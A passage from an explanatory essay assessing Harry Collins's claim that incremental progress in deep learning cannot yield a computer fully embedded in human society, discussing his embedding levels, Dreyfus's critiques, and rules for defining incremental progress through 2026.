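# Can incremental progress in deep learning produce a computer fully embedded in human society? The impossibility claim and what would refute it

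## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A long-running dispute in artificial intelligence (AI) is whether steady improvement of existing methods will produce a machine that can live among people and understand them as they understand one another. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who had spent years observing gravitational-wave physicists, thought it would not. In *Artifictional Intelligence*, Collins (2018) argued that a run of startling successes had led people to lose sight of the machines' limits. He thought the immediate danger was that people would submit to stupid computers, and he called this the Surrender.

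Collins's argument in the book comes down to two propositions, which the website Conversational Leadership quotes. The first, the fluency claim, is that unless a computer is "fully embedded in normal human society", it will not be fluent in a language such as English, pass a severe Turing test (a long examination in conversation by skilled judges) or have full human-like intelligence. The second, the embedding claim, is that incremental improvement of current techniques will not produce a fully embedded computer. "Embedded" here means, roughly, able to take up a society's shared understandings and use them with other people as its human members do.

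Collins argues that incremental progress in deep learning does not bring fluency, because fluency requires embedding in society and incremental progress does not bring embedding. He needs both claims to reach his conclusion. If only the first were true, engineers might still produce a fluent computer by enlarging existing networks until it became embedded. If only the second were true, a computer might become fluent without being embedded.

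If a computer built by small steps from existing methods passed a severe Turing test, at least one of the two propositions would be false, but the result alone would not show which. The embedding claim would be false if the machine had become embedded in human society. Otherwise, the fluency claim would be false, because the machine would be fluent without being embedded.

Neither proposition rules out human-like AI permanently. In *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, Collins (2021) wrote that he would be "delighted" to see a machine reach the standard he had set. He told Justin Richards, in an interview for BCS, the British professional body for computing, that somebody first had to make a breakthrough, which would come only when people saw that the task was to make social machines.

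### The techniques in question

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely resembling nerve cells, with connections of adjustable strength between them. Engineers train it by giving it an input, such as the pixels of a handwritten letter, comparing the output with the right answer, and having the computer shift each connection slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network recognises new images of letters. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, contrasts this with the older practice of interviewing human experts and writing what they said into code. A network can pick up new rules from a changing society without anyone inserting them, which makes it the more promising approach for a sociologist.

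Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, each of which processes the output of the previous one. Neural networks date from the 1950s and 1960s, but they gave disappointing results for decades. In *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Collins's book, Baum (2020) attributes deep learning's recent success largely to the arrival of very large datasets, many from the internet, and the computing power to process them.

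In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions rather than by copying right answers. It receives a numerical reward when its actions turn out well, and adjusts itself to make the rewarded actions more likely. For example, a chess program can play millions of games against itself and become more likely to choose the kinds of moves that led to wins.

A large language model is a very large neural network that takes in text and estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes by repeating this step. In pretraining, the first stage, it is trained to make these predictions on an enormous body of text. Post-training then makes the model usable. People write example answers or rate the model's own, or a program checks its mathematics and code, and further training (often reinforcement learning) makes answers like the good ones more likely. An AI agent is usually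 a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it finishes the task or stops without finishing.

Deep learning and reinforcement learning were well established when Collins's book came out in September 2018. Language models that could hold a long conversation, and the agents built on them, came later. Whether the claim covers these systems depends largely on whether they count as incremental progress on what existed in 2018.

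The Turing test dates from 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a trial of whether anyone can tell them from people in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a version in which a woman and a computer sit in separate closed rooms while a judge puts typed questions to both. The computer passes if the judge can do no better than chance at identifying which room it is in. That description doesn't specify how long the conversation lasts or how good the judge is. Collins partly concedes that ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s, might pass an undemanding version. Baum accepts that programs have already passed some versions, but is persuaded by Collins that those were too easy. The severe test has highly skilled judges, a wide range of questions and plenty of time.

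### The successes of the time

Collins was writing after two decades in which machines had beaten top human players at one game after another. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, and IBM's Watson had beaten the two best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won four out of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many in the field had thought such a victory was at least a few decades away. A successor, AlphaZero, then taught itself to play both chess and Go at championship level in days.

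Collins was impressed, but he did not think the games were relevant to his question. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a fixed end, unlike conversation. He wrote that, to show the ability he had in mind, a machine playing in April 2020 would have had to make some small talk about the coronavirus before its first move.

Translation was the harder case for Collins, because there deep learning was handling language itself, and handling it well. He looked for sentences it got wrong. One was "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small." To put this into French, a translator has to know what "it" refers to, since the word for trophy is masculine and the word for suitcase is feminine. A person sees at once that the suitcase was too small. Google Translate chose the trophy, and did so again when Collins changed "small" to "big". He also translated phrases into another language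 and back. According to Baum, "I field at short leg", a remark about one's position on a cricket pitch, came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers play cricket, but came back from French as "I plant with short leg". The software did well only where people had already written a lot of the relevant kind of text.

The trophy sentence soon lost its force as an example. It is a Winograd schema, a type of sentence in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. By September 2020 the computer scientist Ernest Davis was telling Collins that machines now got about 90 per cent of these right. Collins answered that engineers can always repair a failure once someone points it out, and that a living language keeps producing new ones. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the case now rests on a prediction that mistakes of this sort will keep turning up, rather than on any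 particular mistake. That prediction can be tested only on later systems.

### Dreyfus, the tree and the rocket

The suspicion that early success misleads is older than deep learning. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed AI's record in games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in each. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the program he had written with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. In translation, researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954. Five government agencies then spent about 16 million dollars on translation over ten years, and Dreyfus judged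 the result the field's most unequivocal failure. He quoted the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's explanation that researchers had solved many problems quickly and felt close to the end, but those were the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

Dreyfus, as Collins reports, said that AI enthusiasts tend to think climbing a tree is the first step to reaching the Moon. In this analogy, the climber does gain height, and the gain could even be measured month by month. The mistake is to conclude from this progress that the climber will reach the Moon, since climbing can take him no higher than the top of the tree.

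Collins has his own version of the comparison to climbing a tree to reach the Moon. In 2021 he wrote that with deep learning "we have taken a low altitude flight in a rocket". This concedes more than he may have intended, because a rocket, unlike a tree, is the right sort of machine for reaching the Moon and may need only more fuel. Read literally, the comparison is weaker than the embedding claim, as are some other remarks in the same article. Collins left open whether a huge increase in capacity would get deep learning there, as some of its practitioners believed. He also thought that better and better pattern recognisers were part of the most promising route, though he called this a hunch outside his expertise.

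The upgrade had some justification. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described early AI as a contest between two programmes, one using computers to manipulate symbols and the other using them to model the brain. The failures of 1965 came mostly from the first, and deep learning descends from the second, so criticism of hand-written rules does not automatically apply to networks that learn.

Dreyfus was right that Simon's timetable was unrealistic, but, as Collins tells it, he also became notorious for wrongly predicting that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. He argued that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, while a computer can only search a tree of moves and replies that soon grows beyond any machine's reach. Following that tree to the end of the game would indeed take a computer many times bigger than the universe, but programs didn't need to search that far.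 Faster chips let them look a little further ahead every few years, and that was enough when combined with a way of estimating the strength of a position. Collins excuses Dreyfus because this took everyone by surprise. The episode is still a problem for the embedding claim, because incremental progress on an existing technique reached a target that an informed critic had said it could not reach.

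Anthony Oettinger, who had built that first mechanical dictionary, saw early that slow progress doesn't show whether a problem is impossible or only very hard. In his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he observed that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, though it might be normal when overcoming enormous difficulties.

### Other claims of the same kind

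Many critics have argued that the methods of their day will not reach some goal, but they differ in the goal, the path they rule out and how strongly they rule it out. The path Dreyfus ruled out in 1965 was very broad. He thought significant progress on some kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for computers entirely unlike digital ones. The psychologist Gary Marcus holds that deep learning alone will not give machines reliable understanding, and wants to combine it with older methods that build knowledge in explicitly. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, doubts only that large language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and expects other kinds of neural network to do better. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go furthest, arguing on mathematical grounds that no computer will ever match human intelligence.

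Evidence against one of these claims need not count against the others. If a new kind of network, unlike anything in use in 2018, became a full participant in human society, Landgrebe and Smith would be wrong, but Collins might well be right. The critics also disagree about the remedy. Collins shares much of Marcus's diagnosis, but he objects that a machine built with a large stock of Western common sense could not absorb other cultures as a child can, and he calls such additions Band-aids.

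### How reviewers received the book

Reviews of Collins's book were mostly respectful. Barbara Kiser wrote in *Nature* that he had probed fears about AI "trenchantly and in considerable detail", a line the publisher reprints among the book's endorsements. In *Computer says*, a review for the British Psychological Society, Timms (2018) was persuaded by the argument that human-like AI is distant, but complained that Collins tried to put every human element of the debate into sociological terms and so left out motivation, evolution and how organisms learn.

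Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gave the argument its closest reading. He thought Collins was probably right about the limits of deep learning in language, and noted that Marcus and Davis had made much the same argument with more authority. He also thought the book covered the techniques themselves in too little detail, especially the alternatives to deep learning. This is a serious gap in a case against incremental progress, because the reader learns little about which changes would count as more than incremental.

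Baum's main doubt was about how much social interaction advanced AI needs. Around 2010 he had taken part in a survey of specialists in general-purpose AI about whether such a system would need a physical robot body, a virtual one, or only a channel for text or voice. Most thought text or voice would probably be enough. Baum suspected that they were right and that engineers could develop advanced AI with relatively limited interaction, though he called the matter difficult to resolve. The survey supports him less than it seems to, because it was about bodies, and a system that only reads and writes can still have a great deal of contact with people. His suspicion also mainly concerns the fluency claim. If a machine can master language with little social contact, Collins was wrong about what fluency requires, but the embedding claim could still be true.

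## What would it mean for a computer to be fully embedded in human society?

How much contact with people a machine needs depends on what the contact is supposed to achieve. Collins describes the goal with a six-level scale of AI that first appeared in his 2018 book. The table is based on the simpler version he gave in 2021.

| Level | Collins's name | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
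| I | Engineered intelligence | It does a job automatically, and few people think of it as intelligent in a human way | The controller of a washing machine or a power station |
| II | Asymmetrical prostheses | It does a job that a person once did, and people make up for its blindness to context | A calculator, Siri |
| III | Symmetrical culture-consumers | It copes with people's broken communication as well as they cope with its own | HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* |
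| IV | Humanity-challenging culture-consumers | It does the same by broadly the process that humans use | A silicon machine that thinks as people do |
| V | Autonomous human-like society | Groups of such machines develop human-like cultures of their own | Silver-skinned machines that pull away from the people around them |
| VI | Autonomous alien society | The machines' culture is not human-like | The heptapods of the film *Arrival* |

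The embedding claim is about the step from Level II to Level III. In 2021 Collins put the AI of the time at the top of Level II and thought the next step was huge.

The other borders matter less. Levels I and II differ only in how far people regard a device as intelligent. Levels III and IV differ in mechanism, since a Level III machine may work quite unlike a brain and need not be conscious. So by Collins's own criterion, running on statistics does not disqualify a machine that converses as people do. At Level VI, nobody would know what to ask in a Turing test. Collins compares this to judging whether a machine speaks Chinese when the judge does not.

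### Who does the repairing

A prosthesis, in Collins's sense, is anything that fits into society and does a job that a person used to do. Level II prostheses are asymmetrical because people repair the machines' communication, mostly without noticing, but the machines can't do the same for people. Repair means using social context to make sense of incomplete, damaged or inappropriate communication. People also do it for one another all the time. When someone mutters, the listener usually works out the words from the situation without asking for them again.

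Collins gives the example of using a pocket calculator to convert his height from 69 inches to centimetres. He multiplies 69 by 2.54, the number of centimetres in an inch, and gets 175.26. The product is right, but it is too precise to be his height. The last digit stands for a tenth of a millimetre, and his breathing and the state of his hair change his height by more than that. The input was not exact enough either, since someone who measures 69 inches to the nearest inch may be anything from 174.0 to 176.5 centimetres tall. Collins reads the answer as 175 without thinking about it. He is then inclined to say that the calculator is better at arithmetic than he is, although knowing how far to round is part of being good at arithmetic.

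How a calculator should round depends on what the number is for. It would be easy to make one that always rounds to the nearest centimetre, but an engineer cutting a steel shaft 69 inches long may need the tenth of a millimetre, and he presses the same keys as someone who needs only the nearest centimetre.

A Level III machine would have to make the corresponding repairs to what people give it. If a customer at a tailor's wrote down his height as 96 inches, the assistant would guess that he meant 69, because she could see that he was not eight feet tall. The calculator converts 96 inches to 243.84 centimetres. Collins mentions spell-checkers and predictive text as attempts at this kind of repair, but in 2021 he thought them "clunky toys". Large language models can also use the words around the number, so one trained on how people talk about height could well answer "about 175" without any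 special rule. The calculator example therefore illustrates repair well, but it is a poor guide to where newer systems fail.

Symmetry does not require perfection, so a Level III machine could mishear and have to ask again about as often as a person does.

### The thermometer and the liquid

To repair a remark, a listener has to know the society it comes from. Collins thinks this knowledge belongs first to the society, and to its individual members only because they live in it. In 2024 he compared a person to a thermometer dipped into a liquid. A person's fluency depends on the society around him, just as the thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of the liquid, and most of what his brain does is extract knowledge from the groups he lives in. Collins made the same point to Richards when he said that a brain can recognise a cricket bat only if its owner's society has cricket bats.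 An accurate diagram of the brain would therefore have an extra layer at the top, made up of the pattern recognisers in the brains of everyone its owner associates with.

To be fully embedded in human society, a computer would need both to be immersed in that society and to be capable of being socialised by it. Feral children, who grow up without human company, have human brains but do not develop normal human capacities. Cats and dogs brought up among humans have the company but never learn to talk. Collins thinks computers are more promising than cats in this respect. He even counts it as a triumph for deep learning that it picks up racism and sexism from the internet, because this shows a capacity for socialisation. His worry is about immersion, because a language model starts out in a body of text and not in a society.

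The thermometer comparison is incomplete, because a thermometer only registers the temperature, while speakers also change the language they speak. Collins's term "culture-consumers" suggests that he does not require a Level III machine to change the language, only to keep up with the changes people make. He places machines that create a culture at Level V.

### Understanding a practice without practising it

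People have interactional expertise when they are fluent in the language of a field and understand what its practitioners do, even if they can't do it themselves. If people can learn a society's understandings through conversation, a machine might do so too, without riding a bicycle or sitting down to a meal.

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes a heated argument that Collins had during his fieldwork in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had reduced noise to about the level the planned four-kilometre detectors needed, and that their extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which puts more light into the instrument and which the larger detectors would need. It had not. Barish agreed that the new arrangement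 might introduce new noise, but he considered this a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental problem. Collins was not a physicist, but he had talked to physicists for long enough to ask a good question.

Collins (2020) argues in *Interactional Imogen* that each specialist in a large scientific project practises one speciality, or perhaps two, and understands the rest through a common language. An outsider who has learned the language may therefore differ from any one specialist by only a single practical skill. Managers of technical projects and sports coaches who do not play depend on the same ability.

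It isn't clear how far interactional expertise can go. Collins and Evans make what they call a bold conjecture that, in principle, a person with only interactional expertise could do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They did not really believe it in 2007, when they began testing people who had been blind from a very early age to find out where it failed. They were surprised to find no limit. They admit that the conjecture is hard to prove, because a researcher has to show that those who passed had learned only from talk.

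### Does the machine need a body?

Dreyfus argued that computers must have bodies to be intelligent. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat responded with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and almost totally disabled from birth, yet according to Sacks she was completely fluent. Collins agreed with Lenat, and added a distinction between the individual and the group. Wittgenstein said that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins thought this was because most of the lion's companions would be lions. If a lion cub could hold a conversation and grew up among people, it would learn to talk about chairs as they do, even though its legs are different from theirs.

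On this account, a Level III machine needs only enough of a body to join in conversation, though that may still be a lot. In 2024 Collins suggested that a machine might have to grow up in a family to acquire human moral judgement. Such a machine would have to understand both speech and text, and recognise objects at least as well as a physically disabled child.

At Level V the machines would need bodies much like ours. A language can contain an understanding of tennis only while somebody plays it, so a group sustaining a human-like culture by itself would need members who could do human-like things. Collins says the machines would have to be able to play tennis, cricket or snooker at about the human standard, even if they ended up rejecting sport altogether. A society of talking dogs could not keep a word for "tennis racket" without continued contact with people.

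The answer for Level III is less secure. *Derived embodiment and imaginative capacities in interactional expertise* draws on neuroscience and psychology to argue that a "derived" kind of embodiment is deeply involved in competent language use, and so in interactional expertise. Dreyfus also replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, even if she could do little with it. This limits what her case can show about a machine with no body at all. Collins and Evans concede that Sacks's account is not a reliable source for their purpose, because he wrote it for a different one. By 2020 Collins was saying he had to modify his position somewhat.

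### History, performance and standing

Collins uses "embedded" in more than one sense. Sometimes he means how a speaker acquired his abilities, which we can call embedding by history. In 2021, for example, he wrote that people embed themselves in society in order to acquire fluency. Baum reads him in this sense, as requiring active participation in society and not just the processing of data about it.

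At other times, "embedded" refers to performance, or what a speaker can do. Collins and Evans treat the Turing test as a measure of how well a person or a computer can be embedded in a way of life. They quote Collins's 1990 remark that such a test shows how far a machine fits into a network of interaction "without strain".

A speaker can also be embedded by standing, which means that other people hold it to its promises, blame it for its mistakes and give its opinion the weight of a member's. Collins's career shows that standing is different from performance. He could argue with Barish about noise, and later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in an imitation game, but he did not think this entitled him to a say in the physics. He wrote that he was embedded in an analyst's form of life and Barish in a scientist's.

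A few invented cases show how a computer can be embedded in one of the three senses but not another. Suppose a company trains a program entirely on recordings of office life and installs it in an accounts department. From the first morning, it copes with mumbled requests, old jokes and half-finished sentences as well as the staff do. It is embedded by performance but not by history, because it has never taken part in anything before.

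A robot could have the history of a member of society but no longer be able to perform like one. Suppose it grows up with a family in a fishing village and learns to talk as the other children do, but the family then switches it off and locks it in a shed for forty years. When someone switches it on again, the fishing has gone, half the residents are newcomers, and the robot can't follow the conversation in the shop.

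An allotment society might also change its rules to admit the program that controls its water supply as a member. The program can vote, but it chooses at random. If it floods a plot, it pays a fine from its own account, and after a second flood the committee sends it a warning letter. The program has standing in the society, but it runs on a timetable and could not explain the letter to anyone.

The choice between these meanings affects both of Collins's propositions. If embedding means performance, the fluency claim is nearly true by definition, because a severe Turing test is largely a test of how well a machine handles social context. Most of the dispute is then about the embedding claim. If embedding means history, the fluency claim is a substantive one about where fluency comes from, and a machine that became fluent by training on text alone would refute it. If embedding means standing,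 the embedding claim is partly a forecast about people, because a legislature could make it false without any change in the technology.

Treating embedding as performance fits Collins best, because he defines Level III by what a machine can do. That performance has to include taking up new understandings as society changes, or the robot would have counted as embedded on the day it went into the shed. Timms reversed the dependence Collins described, writing that AI would not embed itself in human culture until it could use language with human flexibility. If embedding is a matter of performance, the two versions differ little.

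Collins still uses history to explain performance. In 2024 he imagined a newborn child, miraculously able to read, whose only introduction to the world was the entire internet. Collins thought that the child, though human and conscious, would not form a stable world, because nobody had restricted what it took in. This is a prediction about performance, so a machine with the same history could prove it wrong.

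### Why wide use is not embedding

OpenAI has reported more than 900 million weekly active users for ChatGPT, and in July 2026 The Information reported that the number was close to one billion. A product that so many people use every week is certainly part of social life, but we can't tell from the number of users who is doing the repairing. The number could be just as high if people were doing it themselves, by rewording their questions, ignoring odd remarks and correcting mistakes.

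Collins has long objected to treating everything that affects social life as a member of it. His main target is actor-network theory, which he associates with the sociologist Bruno Latour and which treats both machines and people as nodes in a network of relations. On that view, a chatbot with a billion users would be a very well-connected node. Collins argued in 2021 that such devices were not full social intelligences because they could not satisfactorily repair what people said to them. Newer systems may be much better at repair, but that has to be tested and can't be inferred from how many people use them.

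Wide use could make a machine look more embedded than it is. In 2024 Collins worried that machines would socialise people. If people learn to speak in ways that leave the machine little to repair, the asymmetry shrinks even though the machine has not improved. A fair test would need people to talk to the machine as they talk to each other.

### Are large models the sort of thing that could be a member?

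Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is a mistake to see these systems as agents. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into a single number, losing most of the detail, and a large model similarly condenses an enormous body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

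If this is right, asking whether a language model is embedded in society is like asking whether a library catalogue is. People might still give the model standing. Farrell and colleagues point out that it is easy to treat markets and states as agents, and that companies can have a kind of legal personhood. But standing would not make the model a participant, just as having a vote does not make the allotment program a participant.

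Farrell and colleagues reserve the term "intelligent agent" for something that perceives and acts on a changing world, builds and revises its own models of that world, and designs new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine could not do this one day, but they deny that adding data and computing power to current designs will produce such a machine. Their position on the embedding claim is therefore close to Collins's.

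Their argument counts against the idea that a chatbot must be a person because it talks like one, but it gives less support to the claim that a large model could not be embedded by performance. Their statement that these models simply sample and generate text is about mechanism, and Level III allows any mechanism. Anyone can test whether a language model interprets mumbled speech correctly, which is not possible with a market. Their description also fits a bare model better than an AI agent, which meets at least some of their requirements by acting and responding to the results.

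### What "fully" adds

The word "fully" matters more in Collins's latest position than it did in 2018. Collins and Thorne (2026) write in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that neural networks come much closer to embedding themselves in human societies than earlier approaches did, but that the embedding "is not complete", so the argument is now about how much is missing.

A computer could be fully embedded in a society without belonging to every group in it, because no human belongs to them all. Collins compares a society to a cauliflower, with groups inside groups like florets inside florets. The top level is the society as a whole, whose members nearly all share a native language, a moral code and a sense of what is clean or dirty. Below it are physicists, plumbers, Christians, bird spotters and many other groups. Each person belongs to the top level and to a few of the groups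 below it. Even people who live side by side understand one another imperfectly, as Collins and Evans say of men and women.

A more reasonable meaning is that the machine has the top-level understandings and can acquire those of any group that lets it in. Collins's objection to built-in Western common sense rests on a similar demand, though he also wanted the machine to be able to absorb the crazy subcultures of the West. Most people would meet this standard, though not quickly. Collins holds that a competent human from any group can come to understand the culture of any other, given the right circumstances, but his own education in gravitational-wave physics took nearly a decade. Newborns don't meet the standard because they haven't learned the top-level understandings yet, and neither do feral children, who missed the chance to learn them.

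By this measure, some of what Collins and Thorne find missing would not count against a machine. They emphasise that language models have no access to the talk inside small, closed groups of experts, where scientists learn which papers to ignore. Most people have no access to it either. Collins and Thorne note that the journals of a fringe group opposed to relativity look like ordinary journals to non-scientists, and may fool even expert scientists from other fields. If being outside such groups made a machine less than fully embedded, the same would be true of nearly everyone. It would count more against a machine if a physics group admitted it to meetings and corridor conversations for as long as a doctoral student, but only the student learned which papers to ignore.

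## What counts as incremental progress on current techniques?

The embedding claim is that incremental progress on current techniques cannot produce an embedded computer, so its meaning depends on what counts as incremental. In 2021, Collins thought that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, owed its success on Winograd schemas to ad hoc engineering rather than a deep breakthrough. This suggests that he counted ad hoc engineering as incremental but not deep breakthroughs, though he offered no rule for telling them apart.

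Stating the claim exactly requires a set of techniques in use at a stated date, T0, and a rule that determines which changes to a technique are incremental. The reachable set, R(T0), contains every system that engineers can build using T0 or after any finite number of incremental changes to it. The embedding claim is that R(T0) contains no fully embedded computer.

A badly chosen rule makes this claim either far too strong or nearly empty. If the rule lets a programmer change one character of a program at a time, repeated changes can turn any program into any other. R(T0) then contains every possible program, and Collins makes the same claim as Landgrebe and Smith, that no computer will ever be fully embedded in human society. If the rule permits only larger versions of the translation software of 2018, the claim may well be true, but nobody is taking that approach.

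Loosening the rule for what counts as incremental progress can only enlarge the set of systems that such progress could produce. If the impossibility claim holds under a loose rule, it therefore also holds under any stricter version of that rule. Building a computer fully embedded in human society under the stricter rule would refute the claim under both.

A later starting date can also enlarge the set, but only if engineers took a step in the meantime that the rule does not permit. If they got from the techniques of 2018 to those of 2026 entirely by permitted steps, then whatever they can reach now was already within reach in 2018, and the claim is either true at both dates or false at both. If even one step broke the rule, Collins could be right about 2018 and wrong about 2026.

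The word "progress" may further narrow the set of reachable systems. If every step must improve on the last, engineers cannot reach a system that requires building worse ones first. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, raise the possibility of algorithms that perform worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in very large ones. A laboratory that kept only changes that helped immediately would discard these algorithms.

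The set should also be limited to systems that someone could train. Marcus (2018) points out in *Deep Learning* that a deep network with infinite data could in principle represent any finite mapping from inputs to outputs, but that this does not guarantee that it can learn the mapping. Without this restriction, R(T0) would contain a network with a suitable reply to every possible conversation of up to a million words, because such a network is possible in principle.

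### The starting date

The natural date for T0 is September 2018, when Collins's book came out. A few months earlier, Marcus had written that people mostly used deep learning to classify patterns and trained the networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the connections in small steps that reduce the error. He also discussed systems that combined deep learning with reinforcement learning to play Atari games. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, dates from 2017, so it also belongs to T0.

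People on both sides of the argument refer to "current" techniques without giving a date. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, admitted that machines had trouble with sentences like the one about the trophy, but according to Collins he expected current techniques to solve the problem eventually. If "current" means whatever is in use when someone asks, Hinton's and Collins's claims both change slightly every year.

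Świechowski (2022), in *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence*, argued more carefully that deep networks "as of the current state" were not ready to be the route to human-like general intelligence. He listed five things they lacked, including the ability to learn from few examples and to reason beyond the patterns in their data. In one of his examples, a network can easily mistake a crater in a photograph of the Moon for a bump, because the shadows look alike. A person might notice the time printed in the corner, work out where the sun was and get it right. Świechowski thought it unlikely that one model would learn both to classify the picture and to read the writing on it. Models that accept pictures and text together now commonly do both. That doesn't refute him, because his claim was about T0 itself, with T0 set at 2022. It would count against a claim that no system in R(T0)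 could do both.

### Three rules

Under the **core rule**, a change is incremental if the result is still a many-layered network trained by gradient descent. Engineers may change the network's layout, size, data and training goal. The rule is loose but fairly clear, since anyone with access to the training code can check whether a change meets it.

The **text rule** is stricter because it also requires the network to learn from a fixed body of human writing. This requirement is close to Collins's worry about immersion, but it describes deep learning in 2018 poorly. AlphaZero had already learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and other networks learned from photographs or recorded speech. The rule fits only the part of T0 that dealt with written language.

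Under the **programme rule**, a change counts as incremental if the people making it are still pursuing the same research programme. The philosopher Imre Lakatos used this term for a line of research with a hard core of assumptions that researchers keep while they revise everything around it. In deep learning, the hard core might be that large networks should learn what they need from data rather than have people write it in by hand. If so, Marcus's proposal to build knowledge in explicitly would not count as incremental.

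What the programme rule permits depends on how broadly one defines the programme. The Dreyfus brothers saw a single effort to model the brain that went back to the 1950s, and all of deep learning falls within it. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026. If the programme is scaling, it may already be over. Unless the definition is fixed in advance, a defender of Collins could attribute a successful machine to a new programme and an unsuccessful one to the old.

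### What changed between 2018 and 2026

The table applies the rules to the main changes since Collins's book, with approximate dates for when each change became important in language models.

| Change | Core rule | Text rule | Programme rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer language models (2018) | Incremental | Incremental | Incremental |
| Scaling: larger networks, more text, more computation (2019) | Incremental | Incremental | Incremental |
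| Training on human preferences (2022) | Incremental | Not incremental | Incremental |
| Tool use (2023) | Incremental for the network, unclear for the whole system | Not incremental if the model practises with the tools | Incremental if the programme is broad |
| Speech and images in the same model (2023) | Incremental | Incremental only if "text" includes recordings and pictures | Incremental |
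| Reinforcement learning for reasoning (2024) | Incremental | Not incremental | Incremental only if the programme is broad |
| Memory and long-running agents (2025) | Incremental for the network, unclear for the whole system | Not incremental if the system learns from its work | Incremental if the programme is broad |

Language models have changed little at the core. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. Among other changes, the newer model sends each piece of text through only some of its parts and keeps track of word order differently. The author still finds that the two "don't look that different on an algorithmic level".

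Training on human preferences was the first real departure from the text rule, because the model learns partly from people's reactions to its own behaviour. A strict defender of the text rule could reply that the company collects these reactions in batches, so they are just another fixed body of material.

That reply no longer works for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where the model learns from its own long attempts, which no person wrote, and a program checks the answers. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, gives an idea of how much this can add. It claims that OpenAI used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so all the gains over 18 months came from post-training. The report does not include confirmation from OpenAI. By December 2025, according to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel,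 2025), a supply chain of companies was building practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

Whether this kind of training began a new programme is debatable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, call the arrival of reasoning models a "paradigm shift". But reinforcement learning and large language models were both part of T0, so the new step was to combine them.

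The core rule does not settle whether tool use counts. A language model that sends a sum to a calculator is still a network trained by gradient descent, but the calculator isn't, and the answer comes from both. Memory raises the same problem, because many agents store it as notes in a file that they reread later, without changing the network's weights. Marcus could fairly describe a model with a calculator and a notes file as an example of the mixed approach he wanted. The core rule therefore has to specify whether it applies to the network alone or to the whole system. The reasonable choice is to allow ordinary software that existed in 2018 as an accessory, as long as the network controls when the software is used and what happens to the result.

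With that addition, the core rule suits Collins's claim best, because he was writing about deep learning in general. Under the core rule, the leading systems of 2026 all belong to R(T0) for 2018, so a fully embedded one would refute his claim. Under the text rule, most of them fall outside R(T0), so neither their successes nor their failures would be evidence for or against it.

### When small changes add up

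Suppose a laboratory trains a language model on a fixed body of text. The next year it also trains the model on a few thousand answers that people wrote for the purpose. Then it asks people to choose between pairs of the model's answers. Later it replaces some of these people with a program that checks sums, and lets the model practise in a simulated web browser, then in a real one where it deals with real people. Finally it puts the model in an office for a year and updates its weights every night from the day's work. No single change looks like a new method. Yet the last system, unlike the first, learns by taking part in the life of a group, which is what Collins means by socialisation.

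Philosophers call this a sorites problem. Taking one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, but anyone who repeats this step long enough will end up calling a single grain a heap. The same drift occurs when we compare each technique only with the one just before it. Comparing every technique with T0 prevents this, and the core rule does so because gradient descent either still does the training or doesn't.

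The text rule also needs a cut-off, because nearly every model since 2022 has learned mostly from text and partly from other sources. One option is to limit the other sources to a tenth of the computation used in training. That figure is arbitrary, and a twentieth would do just as well, provided that everyone agrees on it before seeing the result.

Collins calls the jump from Level II to Level III huge, but a huge distance can be covered in small steps. To show that this one cannot be, he would need an invariant, a property that every permitted step preserves and an embedded computer lacks. The laboratory in the example also challenges his view that the breakthrough had to start from the aim of making social machines. A company that only wanted a more useful office assistant might build a social machine step by step without having that aim.

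### More computation or better algorithms?

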